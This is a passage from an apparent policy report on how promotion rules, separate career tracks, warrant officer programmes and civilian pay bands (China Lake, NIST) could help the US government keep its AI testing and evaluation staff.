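Congress responded in 2001 by temporarily lowering the benchmark for specialists from the promotion rate of headquarters staff to the average for all officers, and in 2004 it extended the change to the end of 2006. GAO calculated that, with few exceptions, specialists would have met this lower standard since 1988. In 2006 Congress replaced the separate targets for specialists and for other joint posts with a single target, also based on the service average, for everyone who had done joint duty. In 2008 it narrowed that group to "joint qualified" officers, the successors to joint specialists, from the rank of major upward. The Joint Staff has kept its original benchmark.

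The law in force in August 2025 sets no promotion target for officers who do one joint tour outside the Joint Staff and never become joint qualified. In 1986, Congress had used such targets to make ordinary joint posts respectable. Congress also abolished the annual report on promotion rates in 2014, so the defence secretary no longer has to tell it each year whether the services are meeting the remaining targets.

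### Whether boards changed or the officers did

A service can meet a promotion target either by having its boards stop penalising the work or by sending people who would do well despite the penalty. Suppose boards promote 70 per cent of all candidates, and the service sends officers to joint duty who would otherwise have had an 80 per cent chance. If joint duty lowers each officer's chance by ten percentage points, the group still matches the average and the service reports success. GAO cannot tell from its counts that joint duty reduced every officer's chance of promotion.

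Kovach's thesis comes closer to separating the two. Kovach analysed records of male surface, submarine and aviation officers who went before Navy boards between 1988 and 1994, with 5,295 records of candidates for commander, the rank below captain, and 3,227 of candidates for captain. Kovach divided officers with credit for a joint tour into those who received it before 1 October 1989, when the Act took full effect, and those who received it later. Kovach measured an officer's quality by the share of his evaluations with a ranking in the top 1 per cent, a recommendation for early promotion and an "A" for suitability for command.

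Among candidates for commander, the early joint officers had received such marks on 81 per cent of their evaluations as lieutenant commanders, and the later ones on 97 per cent. Much of that rise was inflation, because the figure for all candidates also climbed, from 85 per cent before the 1988–90 boards to 96 per cent before the 1991–94 boards. It is fairer to compare joint officers with others who faced the same boards. The early group had 79 per cent against 85 per cent for the others, and the later group was slightly ahead, with 97 per cent against 96. The Navy had gone from sending below-average officers to joint duty to sending officers who were at least average.

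Promotion rates moved in the same direction for commander but hardly changed for captain.

| Promotion to | Boards | Officers with credit for a joint tour | All candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | 1988–90 | 48% | 65% |
| Commander | 1991–94 | 69% | 67% |
| Captain | 1988–90 | 43% | 51% |
| Captain | 1991–94 | 45% | 51% |

Kovach then estimated how a joint tour affected promotion among officers with similar evaluations, education and family background. For a typical surface warfare officer, a joint tour lowered the chance of promotion to commander by 21 percentage points at the early boards and raised it by 9 points at the later ones. The 9-point gain could easily be chance, but the swing between the two periods is nearly three times its standard error, which is too large to dismiss as chance. If the Navy had changed only which officers it sent on joint tours, comparing officers with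 similar evaluations should have removed most of that swing. The boards may therefore also have become fairer to officers who had served joint tours.

That conclusion needs caution because almost every officer had excellent evaluations by the early 1990s, so evaluations did little to separate good officers from very good ones. A better indicator is whether a separate Navy panel had approved the officer to be second-in-command of a ship. When Kovach added it to the model, the early penalty for a joint tour shrank from 21 points to about 2. Much of the apparent prejudice against joint duty reflected the Navy's habit of sending officers it already rated poorly. The two groups also had not always done the same work, because the Navy had at first treated about 3,500 posts as joint, and the first official list in 1988 included only about half of them.

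The results also differed between branches of the Navy. Among naval flight officers, who are aircrew other than pilots, a joint tour was associated with significantly lower promotion rates to commander before the early boards and had no clear effect afterwards. For pilots and submariners, the estimates were too uncertain to show an effect in either period. In 1991–94, surface officers with a joint tour were still somewhat less likely to be promoted to captain than those with similar records but no joint tour.

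The law's clearest effect in the Navy was therefore that better officers took joint posts, and their promotion rate to commander recovered. Any change in how boards treated a given officer was smaller and less certain. The law still helps future officers, who no longer join a group that boards expect to be weak. But a captain already three years into an AI testing post gains nothing if the Army sends stronger captains the following year.

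Officers thought better of joint duty in later surveys. In RAND's survey, 31 per cent of respondents thought officers in joint posts were less competitive for promotion than colleagues in comparable service jobs. In GAO's survey of 557 officers, 70 per cent said joint duty had helped their careers at least moderately. Nearly all of the people GAO surveyed, and most of those RAND surveyed, were in joint posts at the time, so the results mostly leave out officers who had avoided joint duty.

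### Joint duty as a condition of senior rank

The Goldwater-Nichols Act also required officers to complete a full joint tour before selection as a general or admiral. Because this rule applied to individuals, a colonel who wanted promotion had a reason to seek joint duty, and the service had a reason to find the colonel a post. US intelligence agencies later adopted a civilian version of the rule.

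The defence secretary could waive the condition in five situations:

- The officer's selection was necessary for the good of the service.
- The officer had scientific or technical qualifications for which no joint posts existed.
- The officer was a doctor, lawyer, chaplain or member of a similar profession.
- The officer was already at least 180 days into a joint post and would spend at least two years in that organisation.
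- The officer had done at least a year of significant joint work before 1987.

At first, the services made heavy use of these exceptions. GAO found that only 51 per cent of the officers selected as generals and admirals in fiscal 1995 had the required joint experience. The share reached 80 per cent in fiscal 1999 and fell to about three-quarters by 2001. Waivers for the good of the service fell from 25 in 1995 to three in 1999, and in 2000 the secretary capped them at 10 per cent of promotions each year. Between 1995 and 2000, the Marine Corps used these waivers for 19 per cent of its new brigadier generals, while the Air Force used only one.

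In 2001, Congress tightened the requirements for promotion to general or admiral. Most officers appointed to those ranks after September 2007 would need joint schooling as well as a joint tour. Of the 124 officers promoted to that level in fiscal 2001, 58 would not have met the new requirements.

Formal credit seems to have influenced where officers wanted to work. Harrell and colleagues report that when the Air Force let officers volunteer for posts, the joint jobs it struggled to fill were those without joint credit. Navy officers most often told GAO that the main attraction of joint duty was promotion and professional development, while officers in the other services most often mentioned broader experience. By 2002, about half of all officers from major to colonel, and their naval equivalents, had served in at least one joint post.

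A condition of this kind can also encourage officers to do the minimum. Harrell and colleagues report that several services sent combat officers on two-year joint tours without the joint schooling, which satisfied the rule and brought them back quickly. The incentive is also weak for officers who have no realistic chance of becoming generals, and many of the specialists a testing office needs will expect to retire as lieutenant colonels.

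### The 1990 law for acquisition officers

The Defense Acquisition Workforce Improvement Act of 1990 set up a professional corps for people who manage the development and purchase of military equipment. It listed testing as an acquisition job, so it covered the officers whose work most resembles AI evaluation. Its promotion rule, in section 1731 of Title 10, closely followed the Goldwater-Nichols wording. The defence secretary had to ensure that officers chosen for the corps were qualified enough to expect, as a group, to be promoted at a rate no lower than that of all line officers of the same service and grade. Line officers are broadly those outside professions such as medicine, law and the chaplaincy.

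Like the easier Goldwater-Nichols benchmark, this one uses the average officer rather than the strong officers at headquarters. Again, the duty concerned the quality of the people the services selected. Officers also had to qualify for the corps before they counted, so selection alone could raise its promotion rate. Kovach's joint specialists show how strong that effect can be. A Navy panel had already picked them as promotable, and boards promoted 81 per cent of them to commander, compared with 66 per cent of all candidates.

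The law also counted testers together with all other acquisition officers. If a service promoted 80 per cent of 90 programme managers and contracting officers but only 40 per cent of ten testers, the combined rate would be 76 per cent. With a service average of 70 per cent, the service would meet the target even though its testers were promoted at a rate far below that average. Protecting AI evaluation staff in this way would require a separate target for them, although the promotion rate of so small a group would vary widely by chance.

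A promotion-rate target for a group also does not protect an individual tester who reports that an expensive system does not work. If the officer's superiors respond with a poor evaluation, a promotion board may pass that officer over, while the group still meets its target because colleagues with more welcome findings are promoted.

### Merit and group targets

Critics of group targets argue that a board should choose the best officers and accept whatever rates result. If it has to promote a certain share of joint or acquisition officers, it may reject someone with a stronger record than an officer it selects. The rejected officer may then have to leave under up-or-out rules through no fault of their own.

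The Army has used a promotion floor for scarce skills. As Harrell and colleagues describe it, the board first ranks candidates on merit. If the list then contains too few officers with a skill the Army needs, the best remaining officers with that skill replace people from other specialties. The same floor could guarantee promotions for joint officers, but Harrell and colleagues point out that it would meet the target after the fact without putting better officers into joint posts.

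The Defense Department made a broader version of the complaint to GAO in 2002, saying that legal quotas artificially drove the production of joint specialists and that joint qualifications should be one attribute among many when choosing people for joint organisations. Officials also said that the most common reason for seeking a waiver for a critical joint post was that the commander thought the best candidate was not a specialist. GAO replied that the department had never worked out how many specialists it needed, so it could not show that the law was producing too many. The waivers do support one of the critics' points, that a formal label is a poor substitute for judging who can do a particular job. But they concern reserving posts for specialists and provide little evidence about promotion targets.

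Section 662 avoids most of the objection because it influences whom the services assign to joint duty, before the promotion board meets. If a service sends a fair share of its good officers to joint duty, an impartial board can meet the target while choosing entirely on merit. If the services had little respect for joint work, as the witnesses told Congress, then boards before 1986 were not neutral judges of merit. A promotion rate below the target can expose that bias, but it may equally mean that the service sent weak officers.

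Even a floor often lowers the quality of those promoted only slightly. If a board promotes 700 of 1,000 candidates, and 66 of the 100 joint officers among them succeed on merit, bringing the joint officers up to the average rate means replacing four of the 700. The officers just above and just below the line are likely to be close in ability, since boards routinely turn away people who are fully qualified for the next grade. A floor is harder to justify for a very small group such as the AI Scholars, where the next candidates may rank well below the line.

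Another drawback remains even when boards choose purely on merit, because a strong officer who goes to the Joint Staff is not available to command a ship or plan operations for a division. Harrell and colleagues observe that Congress evidently considered a good officer at least as valuable on the Joint Staff as at a service headquarters, but they knew of no study that had tested this.

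## Separate career tracks and flexible promotion timing for technical officers

Under a promotion-rate target, specialists still face the same board as everyone else, on the same date. A service can also give them more time before they face the board, or let them compete only with officers who do similar work. Congress made both easier in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, the annual defence policy law, enacted in August 2018. The services have since changed the rules for doctors, cyber officers and engineers, and have created new careers for AI and software experts. Promotion figures are available for few of these changes, and most are too recent to show whether specialists stay.

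### What the 2019 act allows

An officer may now ask to skip a promotion board. According to Robbert and colleagues, the officer must want the time to complete advanced study, a posting outside the usual career path or another assignment of significant value, or to meet a career requirement that one of these delayed. The service secretary, the civilian who runs the service's department, must agree that waiting is in the department's interest. Officers whom a board has already passed over cannot apply, so a captain has to foresee that risk and apply before it happens.

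*Air Force To Allow Officers To Opt Out Of Promotions* (Secretary of the Air Force Public Affairs, 2021) announced the Air Force's version, which lets captains, majors and lieutenant colonels apply to opt out for one year at a time, up to three times in each grade. It gives the example of a lieutenant colonel who takes a doctorate at the Air Force's expense and comes up for promotion to colonel without having commanded a squadron. The promotion board would likely reject this officer, but skipping one to three boards gives the officer time to command a squadron before being considered.

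The act also lets boards put their best selections first in the order of promotion. The service promotes selected officers over the following year, traditionally in order of seniority. Robbert and colleagues estimate that an officer in the middle of the order who moves to the front is promoted about five and a half months sooner. None of this helps a specialist whom the board rejects, and one who is only just selected may wait a few months longer while others move ahead.

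The services could already create separate competitive categories without a new law, and the Army had recently set up its information dominance category for cyber work. Technical officers in their own category are not compared with future battalion commanders for promotion, but this helps them only if the service gives the category enough promotions.

The alternative promotion authority was new, and it changes the promotion timetable within a category. A secretary who wants to use it must tell Congress 60 days ahead how many chances of promotion each officer will have, and over how many years, up to five. The usual promotion zones and minimum times in each grade no longer apply. A rejection does not count towards dismissal until the officer has used the last chance, and even then the service may keep the officer. But a board can recommend that an officer receive no further chances.

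This could make a large difference to an AI Scholar, who by Fairbank's figures may need six and a half years as a captain to complete a strong file but faces the board after about four and a half. Under the ordinary rules, a second rejection would come at five and a half years, before the file was complete. With five annual chances starting at the same point, the scholar would have a complete file by the third board and two more chances after it.

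More chances at promotion do not create more posts, though. Suppose 100 captains become eligible each year, the service has 80 openings for major, and nobody resigns. Whether each captain has two chances or five, an average of 80 from each year's intake will be promoted and 20 will not. Officers with long training therefore gain places that would have gone to other captains under the old timetable.

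Congress also allowed all the services to temporarily promote officers with scarce skills. These officers receive higher rank and pay while they hold a post graded above their own rank, and the Army may have up to 350 temporary majors at once. The temporary rank ends when the officer leaves the post, and it does not change the officer's place in the queue for regular promotion. A captain could test AI systems as a major for three years, then return to the rank of captain and still be passed over for regular promotion.

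### What officials and officers expected

The personnel officials whom RAND interviewed for Congress in 2018 wanted these powers but intended to use them sparingly. They worried that officers who stayed longer in one grade would block promotions for those below. The Air Force was the most worried because it fills every senior post the grade caps allow. If 700 of its roughly 14,000 majors stayed at that rank indefinitely, captains would have 5 per cent fewer major's posts to move into. The Navy, which has spare room under its caps for budget reasons, was keener. Its officials proposed an "up-and-stay" track, limited to less than 5 per cent of the officer corps, that would let pilots remain lieutenants and work as flying instructors. Army officials admitted they had done no formal analysis of how technical tracks would affect promotions.

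Navy officials told RAND about a lieutenant who took a degree in Mandarin, a skill the Navy values, and missed a flying tour that promotion boards expect. The next board passed her over. The officials thought a deferral would have given her time for both. Air Force officials thought an officer with a strong record could survive one unusual assignment but probably not a series of them. If they are right, deferral could be enough for an officer who tests AI for a single tour, but an officer who wants to spend a career testing AI would run out of deferrals and need a separate track.

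The officials also suggested promoting such officers on condition that they complete the missing milestone afterwards. This would have spared them both rejection and delay, but Congress enacted only the deferral.

Matthews, Ausink and colleagues (2021), in *Championing the Agile Air Force Officer Career*, examined the same powers for the Air Force. They interviewed officers in combat control, contracting, cyber, acquisition, flying and space, and simulated how officers move through the ranks. Most of the officers favored opting out, which they thought would encourage people to take risks with their assignments. Most also supported new competitive categories with their own promotion rules.

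In the simulations, giving every category the same promotion rate inevitably helped some fields and hurt others. For example, if boards have been promoting 65 per cent of 200 technical officers and 85 per cent of 800 others, a common rate of 81 per cent gives the technical officers 32 more promotions and everyone else 32 fewer. The researchers could not model the abolition of early and late promotion, which is central to the alternative promotion authority, so support for that authority rested mainly on the opinions of people who had never seen it in use.

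Since 2018, the Army has become more willing to let officers defer consideration for promotion. Its officials told RAND that year that they would allow deferral only in limited cases. But lieutenant colonels could ask to skip the colonel promotion board due in October 2026, according to an Army message reposted by Army National Guard AGR Jobs.

### Promotion rates in the Air Force's separate categories

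In October 2019 the Air Force split its line officers into six categories so that each group could develop differently without being disadvantaged at promotion boards. The Air Force Personnel Center's *Air Force releases field grade officer promotions* (2026) gives the board results, released in July 2026, for captains in five of these categories.

| Category | Considered | Selected for major | Rate |
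|---|---|---|---|
| Air operations and special warfare, including pilots | 1,578 | 1,211 | 77% |
| Nuclear and missile operations | 86 | 62 | 72% |
| Information warfare, including cyber | 482 | 412 | 85% |
| Combat support | 485 | 428 | 88% |
| Force modernisation, including engineers and acquisition managers | 266 | 222 | 83% |

Cyber officers and engineers thus belong to categories that had higher promotion rates than the one containing pilots, who have traditionally led the Air Force. This is the best sign so far that a separate category can protect technical officers. However, the Air Force decides how many majors it needs in each category, so a high rate may reflect a shortage of majors more than any change in how boards value technical work. The totals may also include captains whom earlier boards rejected, and their share could differ between categories.

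A comparison over time would be more convincing. If cyber officers had lower promotion rates than pilots before 2019 and higher rates soon afterwards, the new categories would be a likely cause. Even then, the rate for a whole category could hide a small group of AI testers who did badly, just as the acquisition officers' target could. There is also little evidence on the effects of letting officers stay longer in one job. *Considering U.S. Air Force Culture When Modifying Career Development Pathways* (Atkinson, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the Air Force start comparing the careers of officers who do so with those of officers who rotate often.

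### The Army's pilot for doctors and dentists

The Army is trying the alternative promotion authority on its doctors and dentists first. Lieutenant General Mary Izaguirre, the Army's surgeon general, said in the U.S. Army announcement that these officers' long medical education can slow their promotion. The pilot removes promotion zones for captain and above and gives officers up to five chances at each grade.

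According to the Army Dental Corps' *The Dental Corps Bulletin* (2025), the number of promotions used to depend on the size of the one year group entering the promotion zone. A board can now choose from up to five year groups, so the corps can aim for a steadier number of promotions each year, and a dentist can finish specialist training and still be competitive.

Majors were the first to face a board under the new rules. Army National Guard AGR Jobs' *MILPER Number 25-421* (2025), a copy of an Army message, says that the board for promotion to lieutenant colonel was to sit from 3 to 11 December 2025. The board for promotion to major was to follow from 12 to 16 January 2026, according to Army National Guard AGR Jobs' *MILPER Number 25-459* (2025). Both messages mention further boards that may keep officers who have run out of chances at promotion, after five rejections for majors and three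 for captains, so captains seem to get only three chances to become majors.

The Army does not appear to have published promotion rates from either board. Officials said the pilot's results would help them decide whether to extend it to other categories, and named software, AI and robotics as fields that might benefit. By March 2026 they had not extended it to the four main categories. *MILPER Number 26-116* (Army National Guard AGR Jobs, 2026), which covers the next board for lieutenant colonel in those categories, including information dominance, still uses the ordinary zones. The Army does not appear to have announced an extension since.

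Even good results from the pilot would be weak evidence about AI officers. Doctors and dentists already compete for promotion separately from infantry and artillery officers, so their boards do not weigh a medical residency against company command. They are also exempt from the grade caps, and Air Force officials told RAND they would need the same exemption for technical officers. The pilot therefore cannot test the services' main worry, that officers who stay longer in a grade will delay promotions for the people below them.

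### A field for Army AI officers

The U.S. Army created its AI and machine learning career field (49B) on 31 October 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2025). Officers in the field build, deploy and maintain AI systems. Those with a few years of service could apply to transfer between 5 January and 6 February 2026, and those selected were to change fields by 1 October. The Army said that applicants with advanced degrees in AI or related subjects would be especially competitive, and that those selected would receive graduate-level training. DefenseScoop could not establish how many officers the Army wanted, and the Army does not appear to have published how many it took.

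A 49B officer may still face the same board as officers from other fields, because a career field is not a competitive category. The field could still give AI officers some protection, because Robbert and colleagues report that Army boards fill the Army's needs in each occupation before the remaining places. The Army can set a number for AI officers only if it can identify them as a group, which was difficult while AI Scholars belonged to many branches. It has not said publicly whether it will do so.

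How far these officers can rise will depend on the number of senior AI posts. Suppose the field has ten posts for lieutenant colonels and each holder stays for five years. On average, two majors could be promoted each year. If eight become eligible each year, six will miss promotion however good they are. In a larger category they could compete for posts outside AI, but the board would then compare them with a wider range of officers. A small specialist field needs enough senior posts from the start, or up-or-out rules will force its members to leave even when their work is valued.

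The Army is also considering AI posts for warrant officers, technical experts who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. It already has warrant officers in software. At least seven sergeants from its in-house software unit qualified for that role in June 2026 (Morris, 2026, *Army Software Factory NCOs become warrant officers*).

### Warrant officers return to the Air Force

In 2024, the Air Force brought back warrant officers for cyber and information technology, after training none for 66 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects 78 Airmen for First Warrant Officer Class in 66 Years* reports that 433 people submitted complete applications for 60 places, and that the Air Force raised the number of places to 78.

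The school expected to have produced about 120 graduates by early fiscal 2026 and planned about 150 more that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Second Batch of Air Force Warrant Officers Graduate in Alabama*. About 200 people had graduated by February 2026, and the total would have reached about 270 by the end of September if every class ran as planned. Early planning documents had allowed for up to 250 new warrant officers a year, 50 of them senior, according to the magazine's *Warrant Officer Selection Rates Will Be Low with Fierce Competition, Few Spots*.

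The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Guidance Memorandum Reimplementing Warrant Officers* (2026) makes new warrant officers eligible for the second of five grades after two years and requires a promotion board for the top three. No more than 5 per cent may hold the highest grade, or about ten people in a corps of 200. The memorandum refers to mandatory departure dates for chief warrant officers whom boards have twice passed over, so up-or-out still applies in some form. It also confirms that the official list of joint-duty jobs includes no warrant officer posts.

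The memorandum, dated 4 February 2026, requires the Air Force to assign warrant officers to posts meant for them. The next day Brigadier General-select Lauren Courchaine, who directs communications and cyber operations at Air Force headquarters, told a conference that no such posts existed. According to AFCEA's *Next Steps for the Air Force Warrant Officer Program*, units had been eager for warrant officers, but demand fell sharply when the Air Force tried to create the posts and units had to give up an officer post for each warrant officer.

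The programme had no funding beyond 2027, and Courchaine wanted figures to prove its value to the people who set the budget. The Air Force also still had to work out how its warrant officers would reach the higher grades, as its first warrant officer at the top grade had come from the Army.

Retention figures will not be very informative for several years. Warrant officers owe five years of service after training, so those who graduated in December 2024 cannot freely leave until December 2029. They will not reach the two-year mark for their first promotion until December 2026, unless they received credit for earlier experience.

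An earlier RAND study gives some reason for concern about retention. The researchers expected that using warrant officers as pilots would save the Air Force between $4 million and $30 million but cause it to lose more pilots, Air Force Times (2018) reported. They preferred a flying-only track for about 1,000 majors and lieutenant colonels, which would appeal to talented officers who wanted to keep flying despite knowing it would hurt their promotion prospects. Pilots and cyber experts have different job markets, but both can often earn more outside the military. The flying-only proposal also offered specialist work to people who were already fairly senior, while a new warrant officer starts at the bottom of a separate rank structure.

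### Whether to keep specialists apart

The main objection to separate tracks is that they isolate specialists. Officers who only work in AI may lose touch with the units that use their systems, and they may never qualify for senior command. In Fairbank's experience at the Army's AI centre, infantry officers built the best infantry tools, which supports the first concern. The Marine Corps has seen the second problem with its finance officers. It gave them their own competitive category, and many reportedly came to resent it because they could no longer take the varied postings they had enjoyed.

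But the Marine Corps had made that change because finance officers struggled to win promotion against other Marines, which left important finance posts empty. Navy officials told RAND about a similar risk. Promotion boards for the Navy's main category choose officers largely for their suitability to command at sea. When the Navy considered moving some cyber officers into that category, officials worried that these officers would have trouble competing because they had fewer opportunities to command.

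The finance officers complained about where they could serve, but their new category did not have to restrict that. A service could have AI officers compete with one another for promotion and still send them to operational units every few years. It could also keep a mixed category and change the promotion board. Robbert and colleagues point out that service leaders choose board members and write their instructions, so they could include technical officers and tell the board how to value their work. Leaders can make this change easily, but they can also easily reverse it the next year by choosing different members and writing different instructions.

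In August 2026, RAND recommended AI training across many Air Force career fields instead of only for technical specialists, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026). Officers and warrant officers would earn short certificates over their careers, and the Air Force would consider taking these into account in promotions and assignments. The researchers found little evidence on how such certificates work in military or government organisations, so they recommended trials first.

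Wider training would give specialists more colleagues who understand their findings, but it would not replace people who have spent years testing AI systems. A training certificate is also unlikely to make up for not having held a command when a promotion board compares officers' records.

A mixed promotion category with deferral makes more sense for officers who test AI for one tour and then return to their branch, because they will need command experience anyway. Officers who want a career in testing need a separate category, enough senior posts and regular time with operational units. They may also need some distance from the people who build AI systems. The Army's AI officers build and maintain these systems, so a tester who joined their field could face a promotion board that included officers whose systems the tester had criticised.

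Rank matters because a tester may have to tell a colonel that a system is not ready. Warrant officers advise commanders and can be blunt about technical problems, but even the most senior of them ranks below a second lieutenant. Air Force officials suggested to RAND in 2018 that hiring civilians for new technical work might make more sense than keeping officers at one grade for years.

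## Pay bands and technical ladders for civilian scientists and cyber specialists

Hiring civilians avoids the up-or-out problem, but the General Schedule still pushes experts who want higher pay towards management. The US government has tried to fix this with broad pay bands at its laboratories since 1980 and, more recently, with a separate pay system for cyber specialists and cash payments to people who might resign. The evidence from the laboratories is by far the best, but it is weaker than supporters of their pay bands have claimed.

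### One tester's pay under grades and under bands

Pay bands can form a technical ladder, a series of ranks that an expert can climb through technical work alone.

An AI tester in Washington who starts at the bottom of grade 13 earns $121,785 at first and $158,322 after 18 years, at the top of the grade, according to OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026). To earn more, the tester has to get a grade 14 job, which pays up to $187,093. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, would put the same person in band IV of its scientific career path, which covers grades 13 and 14 together. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) lists a pay range of $121,785 to $187,093 for that band, so the tester can earn a grade 14 salary without changing jobs.

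How quickly that happens depends on performance scores. The table below leaves out general pay rises and uses two illustrative rates for performance rises. The higher rate, 2.4 per cent, is the share of payroll that the Navy's China Lake laboratory set aside for performance rises around 1990.

| Years in the job | Grade 13 | Band IV, raises of 2.4% a year | Band IV, raises of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
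| 3 | $134,000 | $130,800 | $125,500 |
| 9 | $146,100 | $150,800 | $133,200 |
| 18 | $158,300 | $186,600 | $145,700 |

The band pays less at first, because General Schedule steps come fastest in the early years. By year 18 the well-rated tester earns about $28,000 a year more than the colleague in grade 13, and the poorly rated one earns about $13,000 less. The two systems break even at an average raise of about 1.5 per cent.

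Managers still have an advantage at NIST, where supervisors in band IV can earn up to $197,200. Other scientists can earn that much if they are promoted to band V, the equivalent of grade 15, but nobody in the bands can earn more. The same limit applies to the General Schedule, because the law ties it to a pay level for senior officials. Without the limit, the top step of grade 15 in Washington would pay about $220,000.

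The government has a few posts above the pay bands for eminent researchers who do not manage anyone. In *NIST Personnel Management Demonstration Project*, Cassady (1991) reported that NIST had 20 of the government's 517 such posts and used them for its NIST Fellows and Senior Fellows. NIST had 1,745 other scientists and engineers at the time, so it had enough of these posts for about one in ninety.

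### The Navy's experiment at China Lake

The Navy introduced pay bands in July 1980 at two laboratories that had trouble recruiting good scientists and engineers and keeping the best ones. The Naval Weapons Center at China Lake employed 5,400 civilians in the Mojave Desert, 150 miles from Los Angeles, and the Naval Ocean Systems Center employed 3,300 in San Diego. Two other Navy laboratories, one in Virginia and Maryland and the other in Pennsylvania, kept the old system for comparison. All four developed and tested military equipment and employed large numbers of scientists and engineers. The fullest account is Musell's *Changing the Classification of Federal White-Collar Jobs* (Congressional Budget Office, 1991).

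The laboratories with pay bands sorted jobs into five career paths, including one for scientists and engineers and one for technicians. Each band covered at least two grades, so the laboratories no longer had to decide whether an engineer's work belonged in grade 12 or 13. Qualified technicians at the top of their path could move into the third band of the scientists' path.

Everyone whose work was rated at least "fully successful" received the annual federal pay rise, and in 1990 fewer than one employee in 200 was rated lower. Performance raises replaced the automatic step increases. Each laboratory set aside a fixed share of payroll for them, 2.4 per cent at China Lake and 2.3 per cent in San Diego, and divided it according to the points employees earned in their appraisals. From 1984 the laboratories also paid bonuses, which could go to employees already at the top of their pay band.

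OPM compared the share of employees who left each year. Musell prints the results, with gaps where OPM had no data.

| Share of staff leaving (%) | 1981 | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All white-collar staff, comparison laboratories | 8.7 | 12.3 | 13.6 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| All white-collar staff, banded laboratories | 8.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
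| Top-rated scientists and other professionals, comparison laboratories | – | 6.7 | 10.4 | 7.3 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Top-rated scientists and other professionals, banded laboratories | – | 4.6 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The laboratories with pay bands lost a smaller share of their staff in every year measured. From 1984 to 1989, top-rated professionals left them at an average rate of 4.9 per cent a year, compared with 7.4 per cent elsewhere. At those rates, 78 out of 100 would remain after five years, rather than 68. That difference would matter a good deal to a small testing office.

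It is much less clear that the bands caused the difference. OPM had no turnover figures from before the experiment, so the two laboratories may have had lower turnover all along. The gap for all staff was only 0.4 points in 1981, which suggests that it opened later, but it had shrunk to 0.2 by 1988. Among top-rated professionals, turnover fell by 22 per cent at the comparison laboratories between 1984 and 1989 and by only 13 per cent at the banded ones. OPM also did not know how long employees had served, and long-serving staff are less likely to leave. The comparison laboratories' figures fluctuate so much that local conditions, such as hiring by nearby employers, may explain part of the gap.

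GAO had already reached a similar verdict in *Federal Personnel* (1988). It accepted that performance pay was workable, that employees were generally satisfied with it and that line managers could make personnel decisions properly. But it found that OPM lacked the data to support its conclusion that the project had made the laboratories more effective, improved recruitment and retention, and proved suitable for other organisations. OPM agreed with GAO's recommendation that it monitor future evaluations closely and prepare alternatives in case the original design broke down.

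The largest gap in the evidence is that OPM, according to Musell, collected no data on the laboratories' productivity or research quality, even though the Defense Department had a guide to measuring both and one of the comparison sites was keen to use it. China Lake therefore provides no evidence on whether better-paid engineers did better testing. Evidence on recruitment is thin too. GAO found that the average college grades of new junior professionals rose slightly at both banded laboratories between 1980 and 1985, but the laboratories had also increased their recruiting efforts.

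The surveys are more persuasive, because OPM ran the first one in 1979, before the change. Between 1979 and 1989, the share of scientists and engineers satisfied with their work rose from 76 to 81 per cent at the banded laboratories, while at the comparison laboratories it was 73 per cent in both years. The gain is modest, but this is the experiment's best before-and-after comparison. Support for the project grew slowly, from 29 per cent of employees in 1979 to a bare majority in 1984 and 71 per cent in 1998, according to figures in Government Executive's *Coming Together* (2003). Some of that rise may reflect opponents leaving and recruits choosing laboratories whose pay system they liked.

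*Demonstration Projects and Alternative Personnel Systems*, OPM's later review of twenty years of such experiments, is far more confident. It credits the China Lake project, on which OPM had by then published 14 evaluation reports, with keeping more high performers and losing more low performers. The review gives no turnover figures for either group, and the published figures do not justify such a firm conclusion.

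### What the Navy's bands cost

Estimates of the added salary cost differ widely. GAO put it at about 1 per cent a year in 1988. OPM's preliminary estimate, which Musell reports, was about 6 per cent in total after nearly 11 years, for professionals only and adjusted for occupation, education and length of service. About two-thirds of that increase came from the bands, which let people advance past points where the old grades would have stopped them, and the rest came from performance pay. According to the later OPM review, average salaries rose only 2 to 3 per cent more than at the comparison sites over the first ten years, partly because people who started on higher salaries then progressed more slowly. However, OPM estimated that supervisors and personnel staff spent less time classifying jobs, a saving worth 0.8 per cent of payroll.

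The cost of preventing each departure depends heavily on which figures are used. Suppose that 1,000 professionals cost 6 per cent more and that the 1989 gap of 1.2 points applies to all of them. The laboratory then pays the equivalent of 60 extra salaries a year to prevent 12 departures, or five salaries for each. If they cost 3 per cent more and the average gap of 2.5 points applies, the cost falls to 1.2 salaries per departure. Even the higher cost might be worth paying to keep someone the laboratory cannot replace, but bands also raise pay for many people who would have stayed anyway.

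Government Executive's *Noble Experiments* (1996) reported that no federal study had shown that an agency could introduce pay bands without raising costs, and that a Congress short of money was therefore unlikely to approve them across the government. Individual laboratories still wanted them. Congress extended the China Lake system indefinitely in 1994. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1997), the Naval Surface Warfare Center, one of the original comparison sites, then asked for a similar system. The request suggests that its managers wanted what the banded laboratories had. Once the center adopted bands, researchers lost half of their comparison group.

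### NIST and the government's AI testers

Pay bands already cover some of the government's AI evaluation staff, because NIST employs the people who work at CAISSI, an AI testing centre. The Commerce Department founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute, and it was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI later. NIST's pay-band system began in January 1988, after a panel chaired by David Packard of Hewlett-Packard had looked for obstacles to good work in federal laboratories and Congress had ordered an experiment.

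NIST has four career paths, each with five pay bands, for scientists and engineers, technicians, administrators, and support staff. Managers classify jobs, choose starting salaries within a band and score their staff, and the scores determine raises. Supervisors can receive a supplement of up to 10 per cent of base salary, which stops when they give up supervising. Losing the supplement does not count as a disciplinary action, which makes it easier for a scientist to try management and return to the laboratory.

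NIST can also recruit some specialists directly, without posting the vacancy and ranking every applicant. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2019) extended this power to general engineers, physical scientists and information technology staff in band III and above. Faster hiring helps an AI testing office compete with companies that can make an offer within weeks.

New scientists and engineers at NIST can spend three years on probation instead of the usual one. NIST called this longer probation a hallmark of its system when it confirmed the rule in 2012. The justification is that a supervisor cannot judge a research project after twelve months. A new tester at NIST has better pay prospects than on the General Schedule but waits longer for job security.

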